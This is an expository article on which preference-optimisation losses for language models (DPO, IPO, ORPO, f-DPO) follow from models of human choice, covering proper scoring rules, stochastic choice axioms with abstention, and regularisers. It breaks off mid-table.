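# Which preference-optimisation losses follow from a model of human choice, and what non-convex losses change

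## Background: from recorded choices to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on records of which of two answers someone preferred. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to train on such records. They derived its single training loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Researchers have since changed that loss in dozens of ways. Some of the changed losses still follow from a model of how people choose, but others were proposed without one.

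DPO is still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) both describe supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, followed by a DPO stage.

### Preference records and RLHF

A preference record consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer suggests a polite apology with a reasonable explanation. The rejected answer tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it.

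Preference labels can also come from models. Olmo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote every chosen answer and a much smaller model wrote every rejected one, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. A model of human choice is at best an analogy for such data, but the training loss treats them exactly as it treats human judgements.

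RLHF uses the records in two steps. It begins by fitting a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r(x, y), so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. It then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, written π(y|x): the probability of answer y given prompt x, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). For each prompt the training maximises

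average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. This penalty is the regulariser, and the positive number β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates.

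### The derivation of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning by solving its optimisation problem on paper. Fix a prompt and a reward, and define a new policy

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra turns the RLHF objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the KL term depends on π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

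r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The formula also works in the other direction. Any policy reached during training is optimal for a reward equal to β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This is the policy's implicit reward. Its derivation uses no model of human choice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states explicitly that the expression comes from the regularised objective and does not rely on Bradley–Terry.

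The prompt term is a practical obstacle, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to compute Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model removes it. The model gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that item i beats item j at the strength of i divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is e^r, the probability that a person chooses y_w over y_l becomes

e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

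Only the difference of the rewards matters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is the reward gap:

z = β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

The choice function, F, turns a reward gap into a choice probability. In Bradley–Terry it is the logistic sigmoid σ. Zeng and colleagues give a psychological explanation for that shape. Suppose a person perceives each answer's reward with some random error and picks the answer that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probability is exactly the sigmoid of the reward gap. Normally distributed errors would give a slightly different curve. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation.

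The last step is to use maximum likelihood to choose the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. This means minimising the DPO loss, which is the average of −log σ(z) over the records in the data set. Training needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy.

The equivalence with RLHF assumes that the policy is unrestricted, because the formula for π_r gives the optimum over all possible policies. A network of fixed size cannot represent them all. DPO also scores only the answers in the records. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible answers. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only record prefers the first answer to the second. A policy that splits its probability between the first and third answers has a DPO loss of zero. RLHF excludes that policy because the reference never produces the third answer, which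 makes the KL penalty infinite.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The reference policy gives the chosen answer probability 0.010 and the rejected one 0.020, and after some training the policy gives them 0.020 and 0.005. (Real answers are far less probable, but the loss depends only on the ratios.) The chosen answer has become twice as likely, so its implicit reward, leaving out the prompt term, is 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069. The rejected answer has become a quarter as likely, so its reward is 0.1 × log 0.25 = −0.139. The reward gap is 0.208. The modelled probability that a person would pick the chosen answer is therefore σ(0.208) = 0.552, and the loss is −log 0.552 = 0.595.

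Differentiating the loss shows that a training step on this pair raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), both in proportion to β σ(−z). The factor σ(−z) is the pair's gradient weight, which is 0.448 here. The table compares this pair with pairs that have other gaps. Its second column gives the ratio of chosen to rejected probability under the current policy, divided by the same ratio under the reference policy.

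| Reward gap z | Change in the ratio | σ(z) | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 / 485 million | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 (start of training) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.208 (the pair above) | 8 | 0.552 | 0.595 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 485 million | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

Small changes in the probability of each token can produce a factor of 485 million. If both answers are 100 tokens long, it takes a rise of about 10 per cent for each token of the chosen answer and a similar fall for each token of the rejected one.

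### Loss curves and convexity

DPO's loss, like those of many related methods, depends on a record only through the reward gap z. The loss curve g(z) gives the loss on one record, and the gradient weight is the size of its slope. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that fitting a reward to preference records is binary classification, so any loss curve from the classification literature can replace DPO's. DPO uses the logistic curve log(1 + e^(−z)), which equals −log σ(z). SLiC uses the hinge, max(0, 1 − z), whose gradient weight is constant up to a gap of 1 and zero beyond it. IPO uses the parabola (z − 1)², which pushes the gap back down once it exceeds 1.

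All three curves are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. If a convex curve only falls, its gradient weight never increases as the gap grows, so the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly get at least as much weight as any others. On a non-convex curve, the weight can drop again for badly misranked pairs.

A loss that is convex in the gap can still be non-convex in the network's parameters, because the gap is itself a complicated function of them. As a simple stand-in for a deep network, consider a model with two parameters, a and b, and a gap z = ab. At a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, the gap is 1 and the logistic loss is 0.313. Halfway between, at a = b = 0, the loss is 0.693, but a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The loss does stay convex for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters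 apart from the normalising term, since that term cancels and the gap is then linear too, but language models are not of this kind. A convex loss curve therefore does not guarantee that gradient descent on a network will find the best policy, so using a non-convex curve does not lose such a guarantee.

### Proper losses

The logarithm in DPO's loss has a justification of its own, separate from Bradley–Terry. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, trace it to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1971 theory of how to reward honest forecasts. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and a forecaster states the probability q. The forecaster pays ℓ₁(q) if the next person chooses A and ℓ₀(q) if the next person chooses B. These two functions are the partial losses, and the expected payment is

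p ℓ₁(q) + (1 − p) ℓ₀(q).

The loss is proper if stating the truth, q = p, always minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if every other q gives a higher expected loss.

The log loss, with ℓ₁(q) = −log q and ℓ₀(q) = −log(1 − q), is strictly proper. If p is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.611 for an honest forecaster, who states q = 0.7, and 0.765 for one who states q = 0.9. The square loss, with ℓ₁(q) = (1 − q)² and ℓ₀(q) = q², is also strictly proper, and the same two forecasts have expected losses of 0.21 and 0.25. The absolute loss, with ℓ₁(q) = 1 − q and ℓ₀(q) = q, is not proper, because the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.42 and q = 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30.

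DPO treats the policy as the forecaster, with σ(z) as its forecast probability. With enough records of the same comparison, the log loss therefore drives σ(z) towards the true choice probability. If 75 per cent of people prefer one answer, the loss is lowest when the gap z is log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. At β = 0.1, the policy's ratio of the two answers' probabilities must then be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times the reference policy's ratio.

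Real data sets seldom repeat a comparison, and a pair that appears once looks like a choice made with certainty. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that, when no two records share an answer and the policy can adjust each answer freely, the DPO loss is convex in the reward gaps and has its minimum where every gap is infinite. Pairs labelled by a fixed rule, such as "the larger model wins", are close to truly certain, so repeating them would not make the best gap moderate. In practice, the network's limits and early stopping keep the gaps finite.

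A proper loss is a function of a stated probability and a loss curve is a function of a gap. The choice function connects them: g(z) = ℓ₁(F(z)). Putting the log loss together with the sigmoid gives DPO's convex curve. The square loss with the same sigmoid gives (1 − σ(z))², which the classification literature knows as the Savage loss. Tang and colleagues list it in a table of convex losses, but it is not convex. Its gradient weight peaks at 0.30 near z = −0.7 and has dropped to 0.013 by z = −5, where DPO's is 0.993. (IPO's parabola is also a "square loss", but it squares the gap and not a probability.)

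### Three choices inside one formula

The derivation involves three decisions: using KL as the regulariser, the sigmoid as the choice function and the log loss as the measure of fit. Researchers have since changed each of them. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), f-DPO replaces KL with other divergences and keeps the logistic loss, while the family proposed by Tang and colleagues keeps KL and varies the loss. Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley–Terry with models that allow ties. Other variants add terms that don't clearly belong to any of the three. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) sorted more than ten methods by their components, which include corrections for answer length and a margin term (a number subtracted from the reward gap inside the loss).

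Zhou and colleagues point out that in DPO the log loss generates both the choice function and the regulariser. The difference of its partial losses, ℓ₀(q) − ℓ₁(q), is log(q/(1 − q)), whose inverse is the sigmoid choice function. The regulariser, KL divergence, is the extra log loss that a forecaster expects to incur by stating π_ref when the truth is π. They argue that a designer can nevertheless vary the regulariser, choice function and loss independently, and that the loss curve need not be convex. If they are right, a model of human choice constrains the training loss much less than DPO's derivation suggests, and it becomes doubtful what a designer gains by citing one.

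## Models of choice that allow people to abstain

If a designer can replace the sigmoid with another choice function, it matters which functions describe a possible way of choosing. The study of stochastic choice addresses this question. A stochastic choice model gives, for any two options a and b, the probability p(a ≻ b) that a person chooses a over b. In most such models, p(a ≻ b) and p(b ≻ a) add up to one because the person has to choose. Zhou and colleagues want a model in which people can also decline to choose.

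Baccelli and Mongin (2016) explain in *Choice-based cardinal utility* that theorists have placed the randomness in different parts of the choice process. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes put it in the act of choosing, and treated a choice probability as how often one person would pick an option if the task were repeated. Others put it in the causes of the choice, such as the person's preferences. In preference data for language models, where different people may judge different pairs, the probabilities also reflect disagreement between people.

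Choice probabilities can reveal something that single choices cannot. Economists of the early twentieth century came to hold that choices show how a person ranks options but not how strongly the person prefers one to another. But if people choose a over b 95 per cent of the time and c over d only 60 per cent of the time, it is natural to call the first preference stronger. A utility function u captures this idea if

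p(a ≻ b) ≥ p(c ≻ d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

When such a function exists, the probability depends only on the utility gap: p(a ≻ b) = F(u(a) − u(b)) for some increasing F. DPO assumes this form, with the implicit reward as u and the sigmoid as F. *Time will tell* (2018) calls such models Fechnerian, after Gustav Fechner, and traces them to a 1958 theorem by Gérard Debreu. These models can rank two answers, x and y, that nobody has compared with each other. If x beats a third answer more often than y does, x has the higher utility.

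### Random utility

One way to obtain such a model is to describe the mental process behind a choice. Explaining the sigmoid by random errors in perceived reward does this, and the idea goes back to a theory the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. The person chooses the option with the higher sum of utility and error, so the choice function is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors. Gumbel errors give Bradley–Terry, and normal errors give the probit model, whose choice function is the cumulative normal curve.

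Bradley–Terry and probit are hard to tell apart. Suppose answers a, b and c increase in utility by equal steps, and the better answer has a 0.75 chance of winning when two answers are one step apart. Bradley–Terry then gives c a 0.900 chance of beating a, and probit gives 0.911. Even if the 0.75 were known exactly, it would take about 3,000 judgements between a and c for that difference to exceed two standard errors. If the errors have heavier tails, people choose the worse answer more often when the utility gap is large.

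Random utility models don't allow abstention, because one option's total utility is always higher than the other's, except in exact ties. These have probability zero when the errors are continuous.

### Axioms on choice probabilities

The other way is to impose conditions on the choice probabilities and deduce that u and F exist. The best-known condition is Luce's choice axiom (1959). When every option has some chance of being chosen, the axiom requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and b to stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a strength, and people choose it with probability proportional to that strength. For pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If the odds are 3 to 1 for c over b and 3 to 1 for b over a, then they are 9 to 1 for c over a, which is the probability of 0.900 above.

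Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, prove that Luce's axiom is equivalent to two simpler requirements. The options a person might choose must be the best ones under some consistent ranking, and the person must break ties among them at random, with relative probabilities that stay the same when other options are removed. They read the result as support for Luce's view that the axiom is a standard of rationality. But the axiom mainly concerns menus of different sizes, and DPO's data contain only pairs. Several kinds of random error lead to Bradley–Terry for pairs, but only Gumbel errors also satisfy the axiom for menus of three.

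Debreu assumed less than Luce and got a less specific result, a utility function with an unspecified F. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) lists his conditions. The quadruple condition requires that if p(a ≻ b) ≥ p(c ≻ d), then p(a ≻ c) ≥ p(b ≻ d). This must hold if utilities exist, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). A continuity condition requires p(a ≻ c) to vary smoothly with p(a ≻ b) and p(b ≻ c).

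The remaining condition is solvability. If b beats a with probability 0.8 and c beats a with probability 0.6, then for every number in between, some option must beat a with exactly that probability, which requires infinitely many options. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) gives an example in which a related solvability condition fails because the available values of one component are not dense enough. Answers of limited length written with a finite vocabulary have the same problem, because there are only finitely many of them.

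Davidson and Marschak point out that if the set of options is known and finite, one can skip the axioms and check directly whether the inequalities between utility gaps have a solution. They knew of no axiom system for a set of unknown and possibly finite size, and they cite a conjecture by Dana Scott and Suppes that none is possible under certain restrictions on the form of the axioms.

Every Fechnerian model without abstention implies strong transitivity, which means that if a beats b and b beats c, each with probability at least one half, then a beats c with at least the larger of those two probabilities. Davidson and Marschak tested this on 17 Stanford students, who chose between gambles for small sums of money. In a pilot study, people who saw the same pair again almost always repeated their choice. Davidson and Marschak suspected that they remembered it, so in the main experiment nobody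 saw the same pair twice. They looked for cycles, in which a student chose a over b, b over c and c over a. Random choice would have produced 19 cycles in the 76 triples that tested the ranking of gambles, and the students averaged 10.4. The expected number under strong transitivity, with the probabilities otherwise spread evenly, was 10.45. The result supports a utility function of some kind but does not favour any particular F.

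The gambles in that experiment were all of one kind. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a model that takes account of how easy two options are to compare:

p(a ≻ b) = F( [u(a) − u(b)] / d(a, b) ),

where d is a distance between the options. Consider two versions of an answer, one of which corrects a small error in the other. The utility gap may be only 0.5, but nearly everyone picks the corrected version. With F the sigmoid and a distance of 0.1, the probability is 0.993. Two unrelated answers with the same utility gap and a distance of 1 would give 0.622. No function of the utility gap alone can produce both numbers. People in this model still always choose, and poor comparability makes their choices less predictable.

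### Lotteries instead of solvability

Davidson and Marschak assumed that the two choice probabilities add up to one and tried to make this true "by enforcing a choice". If someone refused, they wrote, one could "reject the subject, not the hypothesis". The students in their experiment all complied. Annotators who compare answers from language models may have good reason to refuse to choose, for instance when one answer is better written and the other more accurate.

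Zhou and colleagues start from the work of Doignon and Falmagne (1974), in *Difference measurement and simple scalability with restricted solvability*, and from a related system in *Foundations of Measurement*, a treatise by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. They call their own version KLST*, after the initials of those four. It drops solvability and adds lotteries, which the economist Mark Machina had used in a 1985 theory of random choice. The lottery (a b)_α displays answer a with probability α and answer b otherwise. The person sees only the answer drawn, so the lottery's chance of beating some option L is an average:

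p((a b)_α ≻ L) = α p(a ≻ L) + (1 − α) p(b ≻ L).

If a beats y with probability 0.8 and b beats y with probability 0.6, a lottery that picks each of them half the time beats y with probability 0.7. Other values of the mixing weight α give every probability between 0.6 and 0.8, so lotteries provide the options that a finite set of answers lacks. Developers build preference data in a similar way, by drawing answers at random from a model.

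Three conditions limit which people may abstain and between which options. Zhou and colleagues call one option preferred to another if people choose it with probability at least 1/2.

Bearability requires that nobody abstain between two copies of the same option. This applies to lotteries as well as to plain answers.

The next condition concerns two options that people can each compare with the same third option. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the answers to a request for an indoor activity are a library, a zoo and a maze. If people prefer both the zoo and the maze to the library, and do not abstain in either comparison, then they must not abstain between the zoo and the maze, though they may prefer either one. The same holds if they prefer the library to both.

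The last of the three deals with preferences where some people abstain. Suppose an audience prefers one keynote speaker to another, but some members abstain because they find the two too different to compare. There must then be a chain of intermediate speakers from the preferred one to the other, such that the audience prefers each speaker to the next and nobody abstains from comparing adjacent speakers.

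These conditions have to hold for every α strictly between 0 and 1. A further axiom, monotonicity, has to hold for only one such α. Take six options, L₁ to L₆, with no abstention between any two of the first three, and none between L₄ and L₅ or between L₅ and L₆. Monotonicity requires that if

p(L₁ ≻ L₂) ≥ p(L₄ ≻ L₅) and p(L₂ ≻ L₃) ≥ p(L₅ ≻ L₆),

then nobody abstains between L₄ and L₆, and p(L₁ ≻ L₃) ≥ p(L₄ ≻ L₆). In terms of utility, if both steps in one descent are at least as large as those in another, the whole descent is at least as large too.

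### The representation theorem

From these axioms Zhou and colleagues derive a utility function u and a strictly increasing function F, with values between 0 and 1, such that

p(y ≻ y') = F(u(y) − u(y')) and F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1.

Any shortfall from one is the probability of abstaining.

The proof first shows that the axioms for lotteries also hold for plain answers, because a lottery between y and y is just y. The proof then uses lotteries to meet the solvability condition, as in the example of 0.8 and 0.6. A theorem from *Foundations of Measurement* then gives utilities whose gaps have the same order as the choice probabilities. The probabilities therefore increase with the gaps, so an increasing function F maps each gap to its probability. Since p(y ≻ y') and p(y' ≻ y) sum to at most one, so do F(z) and F(−z).

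F is arbitrary between the points. The axioms also relate probabilities only within a single prompt, so the argument yields a separate F for each prompt, whereas DPO uses the same F for all prompts.

Econometricians usually model refusal differently, by adding "neither" to the menu as an outside option with its own utility. Zhou and colleagues argue that this describes a different kind of refusal. A person takes the outside option because neither answer is good enough, but abstains in their sense because the two answers are hard to compare. Under Luce's rule, if "neither" has utility 0 and both answers have utility 3, people choose "neither" 2 per cent of the time. If both answers have utility −3, they choose it 91 per cent of the time, although the gap between the answers is zero in both cases. With an outside option, the choice probabilities therefore depend on the level of the rewards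 as well as the gap between them. In DPO that would bring back the prompt term β log Z(x), which cancels only because the probabilities depend on the gap alone.

### What the axioms allow

One of the axioms, bearability of lotteries, rules out abstention altogether, although the inequality F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1 appears to allow it. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose the zoo over the maze, 20 per cent choose the maze and 20 per cent abstain. If they are offered the half-half lottery between zoo and maze against a copy of itself, the two draws differ half the time. In those cases 20 per cent abstain, which makes 10 per cent overall, but bearability allows none. The same calculation works for any two answers and any α.

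Restricting bearability to plain answers would not solve the problem. Suppose an audience chooses speaker A over B with probability 0.7 and B over A with probability 0.1, so that 20 per cent abstain. Suppose also that A beats a third speaker, C, and C beats B, each with probability 0.6 and without abstention. Let M be the half-half lottery between A and C. Then A beats M, and M beats C, each with probability 0.55. B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability only 0.4, so monotonicity rules out abstention between A and B. Other values of α lead to the same conclusion. The keynote-speaker example that Zhou and colleagues use to motivate the chain condition therefore conflicts with their monotonicity axiom.

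Oddly, the formula also implies that people would never abstain between different answers of equal utility. Two copies of an answer have a gap of zero, so bearability makes F(0) equal to 1/2, and different answers of equal utility also have a gap of zero. In the tie models of Rao and Kupper and of Roger Davidson, ties are most common between such answers.

Without abstention, Bradley–Terry violates monotonicity, one of the axioms, even though Zhou and colleagues present their framework as a broad generalisation of Bradley–Terry. Take answers with utilities 0, log 3, 2 log 3 and 5. The answer at 2 log 3 beats the one at log 3 with probability 0.75, and the one at log 3 beats the one at 0 with the same probability. Now consider a 50–50 lottery between the answers at 5 and 0. The answer at 5 beats the lottery with probability (0.5 + 0.993)/2 = 0.747, and the lottery beats the answer at 0 with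 the same probability. Since both steps are smaller than 0.75, monotonicity requires 2 log 3 to beat 0 with a higher probability than 5 does. But 2 log 3 beats 0 with probability 0.90, and 5 beats 0 with probability 0.993.

This shows only that monotonicity fails at α = 1/2, but the definition requires it to hold for at least one value of α. We can determine whether such a value exists with different lotteries over just the three answers a, b and c, with utilities 0, log 3 and 2 log 3.

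| | First descent | Second descent |
|---|---|---|
| Top | c with probability α, otherwise b | c |
| Middle | b | b with probability α, otherwise c |
| Bottom | b with probability α, otherwise a | b |
| Top beats middle | 0.5 + 0.25α | 0.5 + 0.25α |
| Middle beats bottom | 0.75 − 0.25α | 0.75 − 0.25α |
| Top beats bottom | 0.75 − 0.1α(1 − α) | 0.75 |

The steps match exactly, so monotonicity requires the first descent to be at least as large as the second. But the first is smaller for every α between 0 and 1, so Bradley–Terry violates the axioms on these three answers.

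The 0.1 in the table is the probability that a beats c. Monotonicity holds only if this probability is zero, so two steps of 0.75 would have to combine to give a probability of 1. A choice function that rises in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.75 to 1 has this property, but the sigmoid and the probit curve do not. The averaging rule causes this because averaging two probabilities matches averaging two utilities only if F is a straight line. Zhou and colleagues list a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1, as the choice function that corresponds to IPO's square loss.

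In Davidson and Marschak's experiment, by contrast, students chose a gamble before they knew its outcome. Under the theory being tested, the utility of an even-chance gamble was halfway between the utilities of its two prizes. An even-chance gamble between answers with utilities 5 and 0 would then have utility 2.5, and under Bradley–Terry the answer with utility 5 would beat it with probability σ(2.5) = 0.924 instead of 0.747. With this rule Bradley–Terry satisfies monotonicity, because every gamble has a utility. But the data would have to include choices between gambles, and ordinary preference records contain only choices between answers.

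The proof of the theorem has a separate gap. It uses a result from *Foundations of Measurement* that requires solvability and monotonicity to hold on the same set of options. Plain answers inherit monotonicity but are too few for solvability. Lotteries can supply the missing options, but each target probability requires a different α. In the earlier example, a probability of 0.70 requires a half-half lottery, while 0.65 requires one that shows the stronger answer a quarter of the time. Monotonicity covers only the lotteries with one particular α. The proof never gives a single set that satisfies every axiom. A set containing the lotteries for all values of α would include the missing options, but it would also include the lotteries in the table, so Bradley–Terry would still fail. The proof can't simply omit solvability either, because, as Davidson and Marschak note, even a small finite set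 can satisfy the quadruple condition and still have no utility function.

A designer can still assume a choice function with F(z) + F(−z) below one, as the tie models do, without deriving it from axioms about lotteries. Zhou and colleagues' main theorem, which matches loss curves to choice functions, requires only that F be increasing, so it does not depend on KLST*. However, the calculations undermine their claim that the axioms give every such function a foundation in human choice.

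## How the regulariser fixes the implicit reward

In DPO, the regulariser determines how to compute the reward gap from the policy, whatever the choice function. The choice function only turns that gap into a probability. Changing the regulariser therefore changes the loss, even if the records and the Bradley–Terry model stay the same.

To see why, replace the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with any smooth penalty R(π, π_ref) that is convex in π. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The reward minus β times the slope of the penalty must therefore be the same for every answer with positive probability:

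r(x, y) = β × (slope of R with respect to π(y|x)) + λ(x).

The Lagrange multiplier λ(x) enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the reward gap, as β log Z(x) does in DPO. The derivation makes no assumption about how people choose, and for KL, where the slope is log(π/π_ref) + 1, it gives DPO's implicit reward.

Answers with probability zero are an exception, because the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative gives each of them its own multiplier, which does not cancel. Zhou and colleagues count that multiplier as part of the answer's utility. Under some penalties, the best policy for a given reward would give certain answers zero probability. Language models give every answer some probability, so none can match that reward exactly.

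### Penalties that come from proper losses

Zhou and colleagues narrow down the penalty by considering training in several rounds, where the policy from one round becomes the reference for the next. They require the trained policy to be its own best starting point for the next round, whatever the new rewards are. They express this with a proper loss, now over all possible answers instead of two outcomes: a forecaster who states the distribution q pays ℓ_y(q) when answer y occurs. The penalty is the forecaster's regret, the extra payment to expect from stating π_ref when the truth is π:

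R(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) [ℓ_y(π_ref) − ℓ_y(π)], summed over all answers.

Every regret of this kind is a Bregman divergence, which is the height at π of a convex function φ above its tangent plane at π_ref. Here φ(π) is minus the expected loss of a forecaster who reports π when outcomes are drawn from π. The log loss gives the KL divergence, and the square loss gives the squared distance Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y))².

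The slope of the regret is easy to find, because a small change in an honest forecast leaves the expected loss unchanged. Only the change in the weights π(y) matters, and the implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β [ℓ_y(π_ref) − ℓ_y(π)] + λ(x).

An answer's implicit reward is β times how much the forecaster's loss on that answer falls when the policy replaces the reference. For the log loss, this fall is DPO's log-ratio.

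Zhou and colleagues derive Bregman divergences from the requirement about starting points together with Savage's form of the expected loss, which is an average of per-answer losses weighted by π(y). The requirement alone is not enough, because many other penalties are also zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise.

That extra assumption has a useful consequence. Suppose one round takes π₀ to π₁ with reward r₁, and the next takes π₁ to π₂ with reward r₂. When we add the two implicit rewards, ℓ_y(π₁) cancels:

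r₁ + r₂ = β [ℓ_y(π₀) − ℓ_y(π₂)] + a constant for the prompt.

A single round of training from π₀ with the combined reward would therefore reach the same policy. With a Bregman penalty, how a developer divides the training into rounds doesn't affect the final policy, provided each round reaches its optimum.

### Why only the log loss uses one probability

A proper loss can depend on the whole stated distribution. The spherical loss, for example, is −q(y) divided by the square root of Σ q². The sum runs over all possible answers, so nobody can compute it. The log loss on an answer depends only on that answer's own probability. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the only proper losses with this property are the log loss and versions of it that are rescaled or have constants added.

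A short argument shows why, if the losses are differentiable. Suppose the loss on answer i is ℓ_i(q_i). Honesty minimises Σ p_i ℓ_i(q_i), subject to the q_i adding up to one, only if

p₁ ℓ₁′(p₁) = p₂ ℓ₂′(p₂) = p₃ ℓ₃′(p₃) = …

If we hold p₁ fixed and vary p₂, with p₃ making up the difference, the left-hand side stays the same, so p₂ ℓ₂′(p₂) must be a constant, −K. Hence ℓ₂′(p) = −K/p, and ℓ₂(p) = −K log p plus a constant. With only two answers, fixing p₁ also fixes p₂, so the argument fails. The square loss (1 − p)² then also satisfies the condition, because p(1 − p) is the same for both answers.

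Zhou and colleagues trace the result back to 1956, when John McCarthy mentioned an unpublished version in which every outcome has the same loss function. Savage's 1971 proof assumed strictly proper, differentiable losses and covered distributions that are partly uniform. In 1979 José Bernardo proved the result for smooth losses, using one function for all outcomes and assuming every outcome is possible. In *Information Measures*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) quote a 1972 theorem by Fischer that also uses one function for all outcomes but doesn't require smoothness.

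Zhou and colleagues allow different functions ℓ_i and do not assume differentiability. But their theorem as stated is too strong, because it requires honesty to be optimal for only one distribution p. The losses ℓ_i(q_i) = (q_i − p_i)²/p_i are a counterexample. Their expected value is Σ (q_i − p_i)², which is smallest at q = p, but they are not logarithmic. The theorem holds if honesty must be optimal for every p, the condition the proof uses.

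A designer can still leave KL without having to sum over all answers. Zhou and colleagues give a construction that treats each answer as a separate yes/no forecast: will this answer occur? With ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ as the partial losses of any proper yes/no forecast, the loss when answer y occurs is

ℓ_y(q) = ℓ₁(q(y)) + Σ ℓ₀(q(y′)), summed over all other answers y′.

The total loss is proper because the loss for each yes/no forecast is proper. The difference between the total losses on two answers depends only on those answers' probabilities, since all the other terms cancel. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, an answer's implicit reward is β times the change in ℓ₀(q) − ℓ₁(q) as its probability q moves from the reference value to the policy's.

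If each yes/no forecast uses the log loss, ℓ₀(q) − ℓ₁(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Zhou and colleagues find this design in ORPO, which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which uses no reference policy. For whole answers, q is so small that 1 − q is almost 1, so the log-odds and log-probability are almost equal. They differ more for average token probabilities. For example, a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.12 to the log-probability and 0.81 to the log-odds.

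The uniqueness theorem therefore restricts preference optimisation less than it seems to, because it concerns the losses themselves and a reward gap contains only differences between losses. When φ is a sum of convex functions, one for each answer's probability, the loss it generates includes a term that depends on the whole distribution. This term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the reward gap.

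Other Bregman penalties have drawbacks. Under the squared distance, the implicit reward is 2β(π(y) − π_ref(y)), which is practically zero when both probabilities are as small as those of real answers. The penalty also changes when an answer is split into trivial variants. Suppose the policy gives two answers probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, while the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The squared distance is 0.08. If the first answer comes in two equally likely spellings, the distance falls to 0.06, although the policies differ as much as before. The KL divergence is 0.081 in both cases. Jiao and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, KL and its multiples are the only Bregman divergences that never change under such splitting.

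### Penalties on probability ratios

For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is the average of f(u) over answers drawn from the reference policy, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It avoids the spelling problem because it depends on the policies through this ratio. Its derivative with respect to π(y|x) is f′(u), so the implicit reward is β f′(u) plus a constant.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) builds f-DPO on this formula. It starts from a version with the normalising factor inside f′, as β f′(u · Z), where the factor cancels only if f′ is a logarithm. The optimality conditions instead give a constant outside f′, which always cancels. The derivation requires f′ to be undefined at u = 0, as log u and −1/u are, so that the best policy gives some probability to every answer the reference might give.

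The table shows several penalties applied to the pair from the background section, where β is 0.1, the chosen answer's probability rises from 0.010 to 0.020, and the rejected answer's falls from 0.020 to 0.005. Forward KL is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. The Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between the two versions of KL.

| Penalty | Implicit reward, up to a constant | Change for chosen answer | Change for rejected answer | Reward gap |
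|---|---|---|---|---|
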